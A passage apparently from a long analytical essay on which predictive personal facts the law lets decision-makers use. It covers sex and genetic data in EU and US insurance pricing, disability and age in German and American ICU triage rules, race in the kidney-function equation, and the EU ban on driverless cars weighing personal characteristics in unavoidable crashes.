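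*Opinion of Advocate General Kokott* (2010) goes further. Juliane Kokott, who advised the court before it ruled, accepted that insurers have to assess people in groups, but thought the law decides which groups they may use. A health insurer could not vary premiums by skin color on the ground that skin color affects the risk of skin cancer. Sex, like race, is inseparable from the person and beyond their control, so she saw no reason to protect it less. She also rejected rising premiums as a justification and cited *Manhart* in support.

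Kokott's other main argument was that insurers used sex as a substitute for facts that are harder to record, such as diet, work, smoking and exercise. This argument is less secure than her comparison with race. An insurer could in principle collect all those facts and still find that women lived longer. Sex would then no longer be a substitute for them, but the comparison with race would be unaffected.

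*Manhart* restricts employers in the United States but not private insurers, whereas *Test-Achats* restricts private insurers in the European Union. In its *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011), the European Commission takes the view that *Test-Achats* does not affect workplace pensions, for which a separate directive allows benefits to differ by sex on actuarial grounds.

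### What European insurers may still use

The guidelines also allow insurers to keep using factors that correlate with sex "as long as they are true risk factors in their own right". The Commission's example is engine size, which car insurers may still use even though men tend to drive more powerful cars. They may not use the driver's own size or weight, presumably because these would mostly be proxies for sex.

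An actuary could test a factor by checking whether it still predicts claims among men alone and among women alone. The guidelines refer to the ordinary law of indirect discrimination and don't prescribe such a test.

The unisex rule does not ban all influence of sex on insurance. Insurers may still record a customer's sex, use it to calculate their reserves, and aim advertisements at one sex. They may also use it to interpret medical information, which can affect the price. For example, a woman with a family history of breast cancer will generally pay more for critical-illness cover than a woman without one, but the European Commission sees no reason to charge a man more for the same family history. The Commission allows this difference because the same history means a different health risk for women and men.

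According to Boonen and colleagues, the directive led many insurers to stop asking customers their sex. Without that data, proxies for sex are harder to detect.

### Premiums after December 2012

Before the ban, the European insurers' federation warned that prices could rise for several groups, according to JURIST's *Europe court rules insurance companies may not set rates based on gender* (2011). Young women were the obvious group to face higher car insurance prices, since they have far fewer accidents than young men.

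Four British price-comparison sites later published conflicting figures. Uswitch published its figures in *One month on from EU gender ruling* (2013). *Young female drivers in U.K. saw premiums rise 22%* (Canadian Underwriter, 2013) reports MoneySupermarket's, *Did Europe increase the price of insurance for women?* (Gil-Bazo, 2016) reports GoCompare's, and *EU Gender Directive* (lovemoney) reports Comparethemarket's.

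| Who measured | Period | Young women | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uswitch | first month of the ban | up 50% at ages 17 and 18 | all women up 8%, all men down 6%; men's premiums went from 14% above women's to 2% above |
| MoneySupermarket | December 3, 2012 to January 13, 2013 | up 22.1% (£231) at ages 17 to 19 | men of the same age down 11.2% (£184) |
| GoCompare | November 2012 to November 2013 | up £9 at ages 17 to 20 | all women down £59 |
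| Comparethemarket | January 2013 and summer 2017 | not given | men paid 20% more than women in 2013 and 27% more in 2017 |

For the same month, January 2013, Uswitch found that men paid 2 percent more than women, and Comparethemarket found that they paid 20 percent more. Each site used its own data, so the mix of drivers and cars probably differed. None of these comparisons had a control group of similar drivers in a market without the ban.

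Changes in women's prices alone are also hard to interpret, because premiums were generally falling at the time. A young woman whose premium rose by £9 that year did worse than most drivers. Comparing young women with young men is more informative. MoneySupermarket's figures imply that, among its users, young men had been paying about £600 more than young women, and that the difference fell to about £180 within weeks. The ban probably did raise young women's premiums relative to young men's, but these data are not enough to determine by how much or for how long.

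The remaining difference between men's and women's premiums does not prove that insurers broke the rule. In Which?'s *Mr, Mrs, Miss or Ms*, comparison sites say that insurers do not price by sex or title, and that men typically pay more because of other risk factors. Some of those factors, such as a history of claims, are plainly legitimate. But a model that used occupation and type of car to estimate the driver's sex would also charge men more, and average premiums cannot show which is happening. Actuaries have since proposed formulas for a "discrimination-free" price, meant to prevent models from using other facts to estimate sex.

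### The adverse-selection objection

Insurers' main practical objection to such bans is adverse selection, in which some low-risk customers leave because they have to pay more than they cost to insure. If an insurer has 100 female customers who cost £400 each and 100 male customers who cost £600 each, it can cover its costs by charging everyone £500. If 40 of the women then cancel, the remaining 160 customers cost £84,000, and the price has to rise to £525. More women may cancel at that price, until the insurer is charging nearly £600 to a pool made up almost entirely of men. The ban would then have left women uninsured without making cover much cheaper for men.

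Oxera's *Gender and insurance* (2011), which draws on the economics consultancy's research for German insurers, forecast that 20-year-old women would pay at least 11 percent more for car insurance. It also forecast that 40-year-old women would pay around 30 percent more for life insurance and that 65-year-old men would get about 5 percent less from a pension annuity. These estimates exclude any extra cost from adverse selection.

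Oxera looked for evidence of that extra cost in the Netherlands, which had required unisex car insurance since 2008. Drivers aged 20 there paid about 80 percent more than drivers aged 40. In countries where insurers still priced by sex, the gap was 60 to 70 percent for men and 35 to 40 percent for women. Oxera inferred that unisex prices end up close to the men's price. But the Dutch gap is larger than even the men's gap elsewhere. Losing low-risk women could raise the unisex price to roughly what it costs to insure men, but not much higher, so national differences probably explain some of the result.

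Adverse selection is more serious when customers can leave. Drivers must have insurance, so a young woman who finds it overpriced can change insurers but cannot lawfully drive without cover. A ban that binds every insurer also stops a rival from openly offering her the price women paid before the ban. Rivals can still target women with advertising, and Oxera expected unisex pricing to encourage this. The objection is stronger for life insurance and annuities, which are voluntary. Kokott noted, however, that nobody in the case had argued that unisex prices would seriously endanger insurers' finances.

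Governments can also keep low-risk people in the pool by requiring everyone to buy cover, subsidizing premiums, or moving money from insurers with healthy customers to insurers with sick ones. Insurers in Ireland charge everyone on the same private health plan the same premium regardless of health, and Boonen and colleagues note that this system depends on transfers between insurers working properly. Adverse selection is therefore a better reason to pair a ban with measures like these than to have no ban.

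### What US insurers may not use

Since 2014, the Affordable Care Act has required US health insurers selling to individuals and small employers to accept sick applicants without charging them more. Premiums can vary only by age, tobacco use, location and family size, so insurers cannot set them by sex. An insurer may charge the oldest adults up to three times as much as the youngest, and tobacco users up to one and a half times as much as others.

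Few facts predict health insurance claims better than health status, so the Affordable Care Act needed strong measures against adverse selection. It subsidized premiums, moved money between insurers according to their customers' health, and at first penalized people who went without insurance. Congress cut the penalty to zero from 2019, and the market survived. Subsidies help explain this, because buyers whose share of the premium depends on their income are partly shielded when premiums rise.

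The Affordable Care Act lists the facts insurers may use and excludes the rest. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 instead bars health insurers from using genetic tests or family history to set premiums or decide whom to cover. The act does not apply to life, disability or long-term care insurance, although some states have gone further. In 2020, Florida barred insurers in all three markets from using genetic test results. Adverse selection is a particular worry in these markets because a person who learns of a dangerous gene can buy a large policy without the insurer knowing about the gene.

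California, Hawaii and Massachusetts bar insurers from using sex or credit history to set car premiums, while most states allow both. Drivers with poor credit make more claims, but the reason is disputed. Hawaii's list of banned factors is unusually long and includes age and length of driving experience.

### Colorado and New York: rules for outside data

Colorado and New York also have rules about outcomes, for models that draw on outside data such as shopping habits and court records.

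Colorado's Senate Bill 21-169, a 2021 law separate from the general AI act that the state replaced in 2026, bars insurers from using algorithms, predictive models or "external consumer data" in a way that unfairly discriminates by race, color, national or ethnic origin, religion, sex, sexual orientation, disability, gender identity or gender expression. External consumer data includes credit scores, social-media habits, purchases and education. Under the statute, discrimination is unfair if the data or model correlates with a protected attribute, it produces a disproportionately negative outcome for that group, and the outcome exceeds the "reasonable correlation" with the underlying insurance practice, including losses and costs.

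Because of the last part, a disparity that matches real differences in claims may be lawful. The statute does not define how far a disparity can exceed those differences. In 2023 the state's insurance division drafted a test that would require life insurers to estimate applicants' race from names and addresses. If approval rates differed between racial groups by five percentage points, or premiums by 5 percent, insurers would have to examine individual variables.

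The division's governance regulation, which has applied to life insurers since 2023 and to private car and health insurers since October 2025, is mostly about process. Insurers must keep an inventory of their outside data and models, make senior managers responsible for them, document how they test for unfair discrimination, and report to the division. An insurer could do all this thoroughly and still have a discriminatory model, although the records would make the problem easier to find.

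New York's Department of Financial Services issued Insurance Circular Letter No. 7 in July 2024 as guidance on existing law. Under the letter, an insurer should be able to show an empirical and rational relationship between the variables and the risk before it uses outside data or an AI system in underwriting or pricing. It should also check whether the system has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group. If it does, the insurer needs a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation, and should still look for a less discriminatory alternative that would meet its business needs. The insurer cannot rely only on a vendor's claim that a model is fair.

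This closely resembles the effects test that federal regulators removed from credit law in 2026. If a lender and an insurer in New York bought the same consumer data, only the insurer's regulator would expect the company to search for a less discriminatory model.

### Looking for a principle behind the bans

Lawmakers and judges have given several reasons for barring a predictive fact, and none of them fits all the existing rules.

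Kokott argued that people should not pay more for something they cannot change. This principle fits the bans on race, sex and genetic information, and the Affordable Care Act's surcharge for smokers. But most insurers may use age, which nobody controls. Kokott answered that a person does not stay in one age group for life. That answer does not cover disability, which is often permanent and which the ruling left European insurers free to consider. The principle also does not explain the bans on credit history, which people can at least partly influence, or why a gene that a health insurer must ignore can raise the price of life insurance in most states.

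The Commission's phrase "true risk factors" suggests that insurers may use facts that cause claims but not facts that merely accompany them. This principle fits only some of the rules. It explains why insurers may use engine size but not body weight, and it gives a reason to bar credit history, since a missed card payment does not cause a crash. But the Affordable Care Act bars insurers from pricing illness, which causes medical claims more directly than almost anything else. Pregnancy also causes claims, yet the 2004 directive never let states exempt its costs from the unisex rule, even while it let them exempt differences that were only statistical. Hawaii bans the use of driving experience, although inexperience plausibly causes accidents.

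A history of exclusion explains why race was the first fact to be banned and why courts have been suspicious of the use of sex, but not why *Test-Achats* protects men from higher car premiums. It also doesn't fit genetic information well, which Congress protected largely to prevent future misuse. Disabled people have a long history of exclusion, yet the EU had no general ban on using disability to price insurance when it imposed one for sex.

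How much people need the cover explains why the strictest American rules are in health insurance, and why the genetic ban does not extend to life insurance. Yet the unisex rule applies to travel insurance, which people can easily do without. Need is also more useful for deciding how far insurers may price by risk at all than for deciding which facts they may use. A 64-year-old needs health cover at least as much as a 21-year-old, but an insurer that may not ask about either person's health can still charge the older one three times as much.

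## Medical triage: which facts about a patient may count

Banning the use of a predictive fact makes some insurance customers pay more, but in triage it can lead to more deaths, because a doctor who may not consider the fact is more likely to give the last ventilator to someone who dies anyway. German lawmakers tried to limit these deaths by letting doctors rank patients only by their chance of survival.

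### Germany's triage statute

When COVID-19 arrived, German doctors had only non-binding recommendations from medical societies on how to ration intensive care. People with severe disabilities complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that the legislature had left them unprotected. The court agreed in December 2021, holding that lawmakers had to act because Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, forbids disadvantaging anyone on the basis of disability.

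The court accepted short-term survival as a criterion but warned that doctors estimating it might stereotypically associate disability with a poor recovery. The *Positionspapier des Deutschen Behindertenrats zur Umsetzung der Triage-Beschlüsse des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2026), a position paper from Germany's main alliance of disability organizations, quotes this warning. A patient's other illnesses could count only if they affected the actual, immediate prospect of surviving intensive care.

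Parliament responded in December 2022 with section 5c of the Infection Protection Act. According to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025), doctors could allocate scarce intensive care only by "current and short-term" probability of survival, and could not consider disability, age or frailty. Two doctors with at least two years' experience in intensive care generally had to examine the patients independently and agree. Hospitals also could not take a bed or ventilator away from someone already using it. These rules applied only if a communicable disease had at least partly caused the shortage, so they did not cover a shortage caused only by an earthquake.

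The statute was unclear about whether triage software could use age to predict survival. It barred criteria that do not affect short-term survival and listed age as an example, but age does affect short-term survival, as Hermsen and colleagues found in their Midwestern hospitals. On one reading, the statute restricted the reasons for a decision, so doctors could not favor a patient for being young but could still use age to predict who would survive. On the other, it declared age irrelevant and was a full input rule, so a program that took age as an input would have broken the law even if it only predicted deaths.

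The Constitutional Court voided section 5c, in an order published on November 4, 2025, without having to choose between these readings. Fourteen doctors, backed by the doctors' union Marburger Bund, had challenged the section as a restriction on how they practice medicine. The Basic Law protects the freedom to practice an occupation, and only a legislature with power over the subject may restrict that freedom. The federal parliament can legislate to contain infectious diseases, but according to the Ärztekammer Nordrhein, a regional medical association, the court saw section 5c as a rule about a pandemic's consequences, which are mostly a matter for the states. Two of the eight justices dissented.

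The court therefore did not decide whether the criteria were right. The operative clause in the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025) declares section 5c void, and according to the Library of Congress, the law now treats the section as if it had never been in effect. The duty to protect disabled patients, which the court announced in 2021, remains in force.

In *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), published two days after the order, Germany's federal and state disability commissioners urged the states to agree quickly on uniform rules so that survival would not depend on where a patient lives. In its answer to Wahlen's parliamentary question *Triage-Regelungen des Infektionsschutzgesetzes für verfassungswidrig erklärt* (2025), Berlin's government said in December that it also wanted identical rules in all 16 states and that the states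 were discussing how to proceed together.

They had made little more progress by June 2026. The conference of state health ministers, the Gesundheitsministerkonferenz (2026), resolved with no votes against that Germany needs a statute that protects disabled patients and gives doctors legal certainty. But the ministers decided to commission a legal opinion, which is supposed to include draft wording, on whether the states can write the statute themselves or need a federal law after all. Until a legislature acts, doctors again have only the non-binding recommendations that the court found inadequate in 2021.

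The Deutscher Behindertenrat wants the new law to go further than section 5c did. It argues that if several patients each have a real prospect of surviving intensive care, doctors should not compare their chances at all, because comparing them can lead to discrimination. Suppose that in each of 100 hospitals, one patient with a 60 percent chance and another with a 30 percent chance need the same ventilator, and neither can live without it. Always choosing the patient with the better chance would save about 60 people, while tossing a coin would save about 45. Fifteen extra deaths are a lot to accept for removing a source of bias, unless doctors' estimates are so poor that most of the difference between 60 and 30 percent isn't real.

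### American rules on triage and medical tools

US states adopted some of the same restrictions through negotiation. Alabama's 2010 plan for ventilator shortages described people with severe intellectual disabilities or advanced dementia as possibly poor candidates for one. After a complaint, the Office for Civil Rights at the federal health department (HHS) announced in April 2020 that Alabama would stop using those criteria. Pennsylvania agreed the same month to stop automatically giving patients lower priority for particular disabilities. Tennessee and Utah revised their plans that summer, and Utah stopped considering how long patients might live after recovering.

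These agreements ended investigations without a court ruling, and each covered one state's plan. A 2024 HHS regulation under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act applies more broadly, to organizations that receive HHS money. It forbids them to deny or limit care by using a measure that "discounts the value of life extension on the basis of disability". They also may not refuse treatment because they think a disabled person's life is worth less or that the person will burden others. A doctor can still decline to provide treatment that would not work.

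Texas and 16 other states sued over the regulation in September 2024, but they objected mainly to other parts of it. In December 2025 HHS proposed changing how the regulation treats gender dysphoria. The change would leave the provision on life extension as it is.

A separate HHS regulation also applies to triage. Since May 2025, it has required hospitals to look for protected attributes among the inputs to their decision tools. It counts non-automated methods as tools, so the duty also covers a paper flowchart used to rank patients. Unlike Section 5c, which gave doctors one permitted criterion, the American rules prohibit several ways of reasoning and require hospitals to investigate.

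### Age

A triage protocol can count age because it helps predict who will survive, or because it measures how much life someone has already had. Someone who accepts age as a predictor may still object to treating an old person's death as a smaller loss.

The health economist Alan Williams defended the second use in *Intergenerational Equity* (1997). On his "fair innings" argument, everyone is entitled to a normal span of life, perhaps 70 years. Someone who dies at 25 has been cheated of it, while someone who lives past it has had more than that entitlement. Williams wanted health services to give extra weight to benefits for people who would otherwise fall short, and to measure the span in years of good health. Because the argument is about equality between whole lives, it would favor a 25-year-old over a 75-year-old even if both would live five more years.

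The philosopher John Harris had already discussed the idea in *The Value of Life* (1985). He saw its appeal, since dying young seems tragic in a way that dying old does not. But he argued that because none of us knows when we will die, everyone who wants to go on living, whether 17 or 70, stands to lose the same thing, the rest of a life of indefinite length. In his view, a rule that prefers the young treats some people's wish to live as less important.

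Harris's reply works better against counting the years a patient has left than against fair innings. Williams could grant that both patients want equally to live and still point out that one of them has had 50 more years. The fair-innings argument, however, is hard to apply to age alone. Women live longer than men on average, so equalizing lifetimes would mean giving men some priority. Williams accepted this, and he and Aki Tsuchiya argued in *A "Fair Innings" between the Sexes* (2005) that men may be losing out. A protocol built on their reasoning would need sex as an input, and probably social class too. Anyone who wants to count age for the sake of fairness but finds it unacceptable to count sex or class needs a further reason to exclude them.

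One defense of counting age is that everyone who lives long enough passes through every age, as Kokott said about insurance. If hospitals always favored the young, each person would gain from the rule early in life and lose from it later. That defense suits a permanent policy, such as one on organ transplants, but it is weaker in a pandemic, because the people who are 75 when it arrives were not favored when they were young.

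### Disability and the value of the years saved

Health economists often measure the benefit of a treatment in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). They multiply the years a patient gains by a weight between 0, for being dead, and 1, for full health. Suppose Ann and Ben both need a hospital's last ventilator, and each would live 20 more years with it. Ann is in full health, and Ben uses a wheelchair. If a year of Ben's life has a weight of 0.7, saving him produces 14 QALYs and saving Ann produces 20, so a hospital that maximizes QALYs saves Ann.

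Harris called this "double jeopardy" in *QALYfying the Value of Life* (1987). Ben has already had the misfortune of becoming disabled, and his disability now lowers his priority for life-saving treatment.

Peter Singer, John McKie and colleagues replied in *Double Jeopardy and the Use of QALYs in Health Care Allocation* (1995). They imagined self-interested people choosing a rule without knowing who they will turn out to be. They argued that such people would want resources to go where they do the most good, counting quality as well as length of life. But Ben already knows that he loses under this rule, and it is little comfort to him that he might have accepted it before he knew.

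They also argue that if a year with paralysis is as good as a year without it, a health service has no reason to pay to cure paralysis. This argument is harder to answer. At a weight of 0.7, curing Ben would gain 0.3 × 20 = 6 QALYs. Raising the weight to 1 would make his life count for as much as Ann's, but curing him would then gain no QALYs.

The 2024 American regulation avoids the dilemma, because its ban on discounting applies only when the benefit is a longer life. A health program can count Ben's 20 years in full when deciding whether to save him and still count 6 QALYs for curing him. This is inconsistent if the weights measure how much a year of life is worth. But a weight may measure only how much people want to avoid a condition, and someone can want very much to avoid paralysis without thinking a paralyzed person has less reason to live.

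Evidence also suggests that doctors misjudge the quality of disabled people's lives. In *Physicians' Perceptions of People with Disability and Their Health Care* (Iezzoni, Rao and colleagues, 2021), 82 percent of 714 US physicians surveyed thought that people with significant disabilities have a worse quality of life than nondisabled people. In *The Disability Paradox* (Albrecht and Devlieger, 1999), 54 percent of interviewees with moderate to serious disabilities rated their own quality of life as good or excellent. These findings can both be true, since a life can be good and still be worse than another, but they make it risky to let a doctor's impression of someone's quality of life decide who gets a ventilator.

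### Numbers and social usefulness

If one patient will need a ventilator for 20 days and two others will need it for 10 days each, a hospital can save either the first patient or the other two. Most people would save the two. The philosopher John Taurek disagreed in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), using the case of a drug that can save either one person who needs all of it or five who need a fifth each. If nobody has a special claim to the drug, he would toss a coin. He argued that each of the six people stands to lose only one life, their own, and a coin toss gives each of them an even chance of keeping it.

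Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon developed a common reply, which starts with one person on each side. Their claims balance, so a coin toss seems fair. If a second person then joins one side and the hospital still tosses a coin, the newcomer has made no difference, as though their life did not count. Other philosophers prefer a weighted lottery, which would give the pair in the ventilator example a two-thirds chance of being saved. It lets every patient count, but it sometimes saves one person when two could have lived.

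Disability complicates the argument, because some disabled patients need a ventilator for longer. Tennessee's agreement with the Office for Civil Rights says that patients should not get lower priority because their age or disability means they need more resources. Section 5c seems to have had a similar effect, since the time a patient will need a bed is not part of their chance of survival. Taurek would not have objected. For anyone who thinks numbers count, adopting these rules is a deliberate choice to save fewer people so that disabled patients are not given the lowest priority, and it would help to know how many fewer. That depends on how well doctors can predict the length of a stay, which varies a lot between patients.

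In the early 1960s, a committee in Seattle chose which kidney patients would get one of the few places on dialysis, partly by judging their social usefulness. It considered their income, education, occupation and church activities. Almost nobody defends this now, but such facts can affect how much good a treatment does. A patient who supports five children may be more useful to others than one who lives alone, so the objection cannot simply be that these facts are irrelevant.

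Kamm's *Morality, Mortality* (1993) offers a better objection. Suppose a doctor can save either A or B, and saving B would leave enough medicine to cure a third person's sore throat. Saving B would do slightly more good, but Kamm argues that the sore throat is an irrelevant good, because A should not lose an equal chance of survival for something so minor. The same reasoning excludes most of what the Seattle committee considered.

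Very large benefits to others, such as the lives a nurse would save after recovering, may count in triage. *Fair Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in the Time of Covid-19* (2020), by Emanuel, Persad and colleagues, recommended priority for front-line health workers. New York's 2015 guidelines had refused them priority for ventilators, partly because someone sick enough to need one is unlikely to be back at work before the crisis ends. The two positions differ mainly on how quickly people recover, and less on principle.

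### How a barred fact gets into a survival score

Section 5c and most American protocols allow short-term survival to count. But hospitals usually estimate it with the SOFA organ-failure score, which can record a disability as if it were an acute illness.

SOFA gives up to four points for each of six organ systems. For the brain, it uses the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates how well a patient opens their eyes, speaks and moves, up to a total of 15. A patient who is alert and follows instructions but has never been able to speak, for example because of cerebral palsy, gets 1 out of 5 for speech and 11 overall, which adds two SOFA points. If the patient's other organs add up to 6, those two points raise the total to 8 and move the patient from New York's highest priority band to the next one. The patient may be as likely to survive as someone who scores 6.

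Tennessee's agreement requires reasonable modifications to the score for patients whose disabilities distort it. The person scoring the patient therefore has to know about the disability to correct for its effect. Software that never received this information could not make the correction.

Race can also affect triage in a less obvious way, through errors in the score. *Equitably Allocating Resources during Crises* (Ashana, Anesi and colleagues, 2021) studied 113,158 patients admitted to 27 hospitals for sepsis or acute respiratory failure, about a quarter of them Black. It found that SOFA overestimated deaths among Black patients, as Miller and colleagues also found, and underestimated them among white patients. In a simulation of a common crisis protocol, these errors wrongly kept 9.4 percent of all Black patients out of the highest priority group.

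Part of the error came from creatinine, a waste product in the blood that SOFA uses to measure kidney function. Chronic kidney disease raises creatinine and is more common among Black Americans, so a long-standing condition can look like sudden kidney failure. Leaving creatinine out of the score reduced the racial error. A different score based on more laboratory results predicted deaths better (0.76 against SOFA's 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing), but it was also miscalibrated by race.

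Gershengorn, Holt and colleagues (2021) offer some evidence on whether the miscalibration changes who gets treated. They applied a crisis protocol retrospectively to 1,127 patients in two Miami hospitals and found no difference in priority by race or ethnicity. However, equal priority can still be unfair if one group would have survived more often, and they did not set out to test that.

*Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System* (Riviello, Dechen and colleagues, 2022) applied Massachusetts's scoring system to 498 patients in six Boston-area hospitals during the first COVID-19 wave, then simulated how many of those who had been on ventilators would have died in a shortage. If only the highest priority group had received ventilators, 18 of 41 Black patients (44 percent) would have died who in reality survived, compared with 58 of 203 other patients (29 percent). With a milder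 shortage, the difference almost disappeared. The numbers are small, and the first difference was of only borderline statistical significance. A simulated lottery caused more deaths overall than the score did.

A hospital that cares about Black patients' survival has little reason to replace SOFA with random selection, but good reason to repair it. Adjusting the score by race would be the most direct repair, but it would make race an input. Dropping or replacing the creatinine component achieves some of the same correction without asking about anyone's race.

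### Race in the kidney-function estimate

Doctors also use creatinine to estimate how fast the kidneys filter blood, and for decades this calculation did include race. Developers had found that Black participants in their studies had higher creatinine on average than others with the same measured kidney function. A widely used 2009 equation therefore multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients. For a man with a creatinine level above 0.9, it was:

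estimated filtration rate = 141 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if Black

A higher estimate indicates healthier kidneys. In the United States, a patient who is not yet on dialysis can start accumulating waiting time for a kidney transplant once the estimate falls to 20 or below, and waiting time strongly affects who is offered a kidney. Multiplying a Black patient's estimate by 1.159 could therefore delay the start of their waiting time. Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021) followed 1,658 Black adults with kidney disease and calculated that the patients would have reached the threshold a median of 1.9 years sooner without the multiplier.

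In 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new equation without race. Its developers did not just delete the multiplier. Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, refitted the equation to data from Black and non-Black patients together, so the new estimate falls between the two old ones. For a man of 50, the equations give these results:

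| Creatinine (mg/dL) | 2009 equation, not Black | 2009 equation, Black | 2021 equation, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | 19.9 | 23.1 | 21.1 |
| 3.6 | 18.6 | 21.5 | 19.7 |

Under the change, a Black man at 3.6 now qualifies, and a white man at 3.4 no longer does.

The developers checked the equations against direct measurements of kidney function in 4,050 people. The 2009 equation overestimated kidney function by a median of 3.7 units in Black patients and 0.5 in others. The new one underestimates it by 3.6 in Black patients and overestimates it by 3.9 in others. Removing race widened the difference between the groups' errors from about 3 units to more than 7, so the new equation is worse under an outcome rule that requires equal errors. Which equation is fairer also depends partly on who should bear the errors. For transplants, overestimates are the harmful errors, and the new equation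 moves most of that harm from Black patients to everyone else.

Measuring cystatin C, another substance in the blood, can reduce the errors without restoring race. It is less affected by whatever makes creatinine differ between groups. Race-free equations that used both substances were more accurate and had smaller differences between Black and other patients. The task force recommended wider use of the cystatin C test, which costs more than the creatinine test. If including race mainly compensated for a poor measurement, a better measurement is a better solution than either equation.

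Changing the formula did not restore the waiting time that Black patients had already lost. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which runs the US transplant system, banned race-based estimates in 2022. From January 2023, it required hospitals to identify Black patients on their waiting lists whom the old formula had delayed, and to apply for earlier starting dates for those whose medical records proved the delay. The Associated Press reported in 2024 that by mid-March, more than 14,300 Black candidates had received credit for extra waiting time, averaging two years, and more than 2,800 of them had received a transplant.

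The network removed race from the estimate and then used race to decide whose waiting time to correct. Critics can object that this breaks the principle behind the first step. Kidneys are scarce, so moving 14,300 people up the list moves others down, including patients who weren't responsible for the old equation. The correction can also give a Black candidate credit for time before they joined the list, while a white patient whose doctor was slow to refer her gets such credit only if she had already started dialysis.

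The opposite objection is that the correction came late and missed people. In April 2023, Anthony Randall, a Black man in Los Angeles, sued his hospital and the organization that ran the network, saying that the old formula had denied him credit for years of waiting. Patients who never had the right blood test at the right time cannot prove that they qualified earlier, and some people died before the correction began.

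The network has a good answer to the charge of inconsistency. The correction reverses a calculation that used race and was applied only to patients recorded as Black. It does not assume anything about a patient's kidneys from their race. The network could have avoided mentioning race by offering the correction to anyone whose file contained the multiplier, but that would have covered almost exactly the same people. Under the British test from *James v Eastleigh*, a criterion that corresponds so exactly to race would count as race anyway.

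The kidney correction's status under American law is less certain. The Supreme Court's 2023 decision on Harvard's admissions left room for race-based remedies only for specific, identified instances of unlawful discrimination. The correction is unusually specific, with a known formula and a dated blood test for each patient. But doctors adopted the multiplier because they thought it made the estimate more accurate, so a court would first have to decide whether using it was unlawful.

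## Unavoidable car crashes: Europe's ban on weighing personal characteristics

European law forbids a driverless car's software to weigh people's personal characteristics when a crash is unavoidable. A doctor can overrule a triage score or a kidney formula, but no one has time to overrule the car's software, so it determines who bears the harm. The European ban is probably the most direct so far on a machine's use of facts about people, but the same law also directs manufacturers to consider how vulnerable those people are.

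### From Rule 9 to the EU regulation

In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed a commission of 14, including lawyers, philosophers, car executives and a Catholic bishop, to write ethical guidelines for automated driving. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) produced 20 rules. Under Rule 5, cars should avoid getting into dilemmas, and Rule 7 puts human life before animals and property. In unavoidable accidents, Rule 9 prohibits "any distinction based on personal features (age, gender, physical or mental constitution)". It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, though under the same rule general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".

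Germany put part of this into section 1e of its Road Traffic Act in 2021. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the government bill behind the section, requires driverless vehicles to have an accident-avoidance system that protects human life first. If danger to one life or another is unavoidable, the system may not give weight to personal characteristics.

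The EU adopted nearly the same wording a year later. Under point 2.1.1.1 of Annex II to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), a driving system facing an unavoidable alternative risk to human life "shall not provide for any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics of humans". The regulation covers driverless vehicles that operate in a set area or on a set route, and cars that park themselves. Manufacturers must meet its requirements to get EU type approval for the driving system. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which took effect in March 2026, added detailed requirements for automated parking but left Annex II, and therefore the ban, unchanged.

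| | Ethics Commission, 2017 | German law, 2021–22 | EU regulation, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal characteristics | no distinction | no weighting | no weighting |
| Number of victims | no offsetting, but programming to reduce injuries may be justifiable | no explicit rule | no explicit rule |
| People outside the car | those who create traffic risks must not sacrifice the uninvolved | not ranked below occupants | not ranked below occupants |
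| Vulnerability | as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users | no explicit rule in section 1e | "should be taken into account" |

Point 2.1.1.2 of the EU annex, which covers people outside the car, forbids ranking pedestrians below passengers but does not forbid the reverse. German lawyers call their version the "Mercedes rule" because a Mercedes representative had said that the company's cars would put their occupants first. The ban on weighing personal characteristics would not have prevented that policy, because sitting in a car is not a personal characteristic. The Ethics Commission was more protective of passengers and thought it wrong to require them to give up their lives for others.

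The ban on weighting restricts the influence of personal characteristics on a car's decisions only in emergencies, since it belongs to the part of the annex on critical traffic scenarios. A car may still detect someone's age and, on an ordinary street, leave extra room for a child. For parking facilities, the regulation even requires special attention to children and prams.

The ban seems to cover even weighting that nobody intended, though this is less clear. "Provide for" could refer only to what engineers put in deliberately, but the subject of the sentence is the driving system, not the manufacturer. A ban on deliberate weighting alone would also miss anything that a learned system picked up from its training data.

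### A child, a cyclist and a wheelchair user

Under point 2.1.2 of the annex, the strategy for avoiding or reducing a collision should take account of the vulnerability of the road users involved. Suppose a driverless shuttle comes around a bend, finds the road blocked and cannot stop in time. A six-year-old is walking in one of its three possible paths, an adult is cycling in another, and an adult in a wheelchair is crossing the third. The software estimates that a collision would have a 40 percent chance of killing the child, a 30 percent chance of killing the wheelchair user and a 20 percent chance of killing the cyclist. If it minimizes expected deaths, it steers toward the cyclist.

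If a 30-year-old pedestrian with a 15 percent risk of dying takes the child's place, the shuttle steers toward the pedestrian instead, because of the pedestrian's age and the larger, sturdier body that comes with it.

Software that counts every death equally and uses age only to predict who would die arguably does not weigh anyone's characteristics. Germany's voided triage statute left the same question open. If the EU regulation allows age as a predictor, the results may surprise people who expect the software to favor children, because older people are fragile too. In *Impact Speed and a Pedestrian's Risk of Severe Injury or Death* (2011), Brian Tefft estimated that a 70-year-old struck at 25 miles per hour runs about the same risk of severe injury or death as a 30-year-old struck at 35. Software that used such estimates would tend to steer toward healthy young adults, which is hard to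 reconcile with a ban that derives from Rule 9, since that rule names age and physical constitution.

A narrower reading avoids most of the conflict. It bases vulnerability on the kind of road user someone is, such as a pedestrian, a cyclist or a person in a car. The EU's general vehicle-safety regulation, whose definitions apply here, defines vulnerable road users this way, as people without a motor vehicle plus those on powered two-wheelers.

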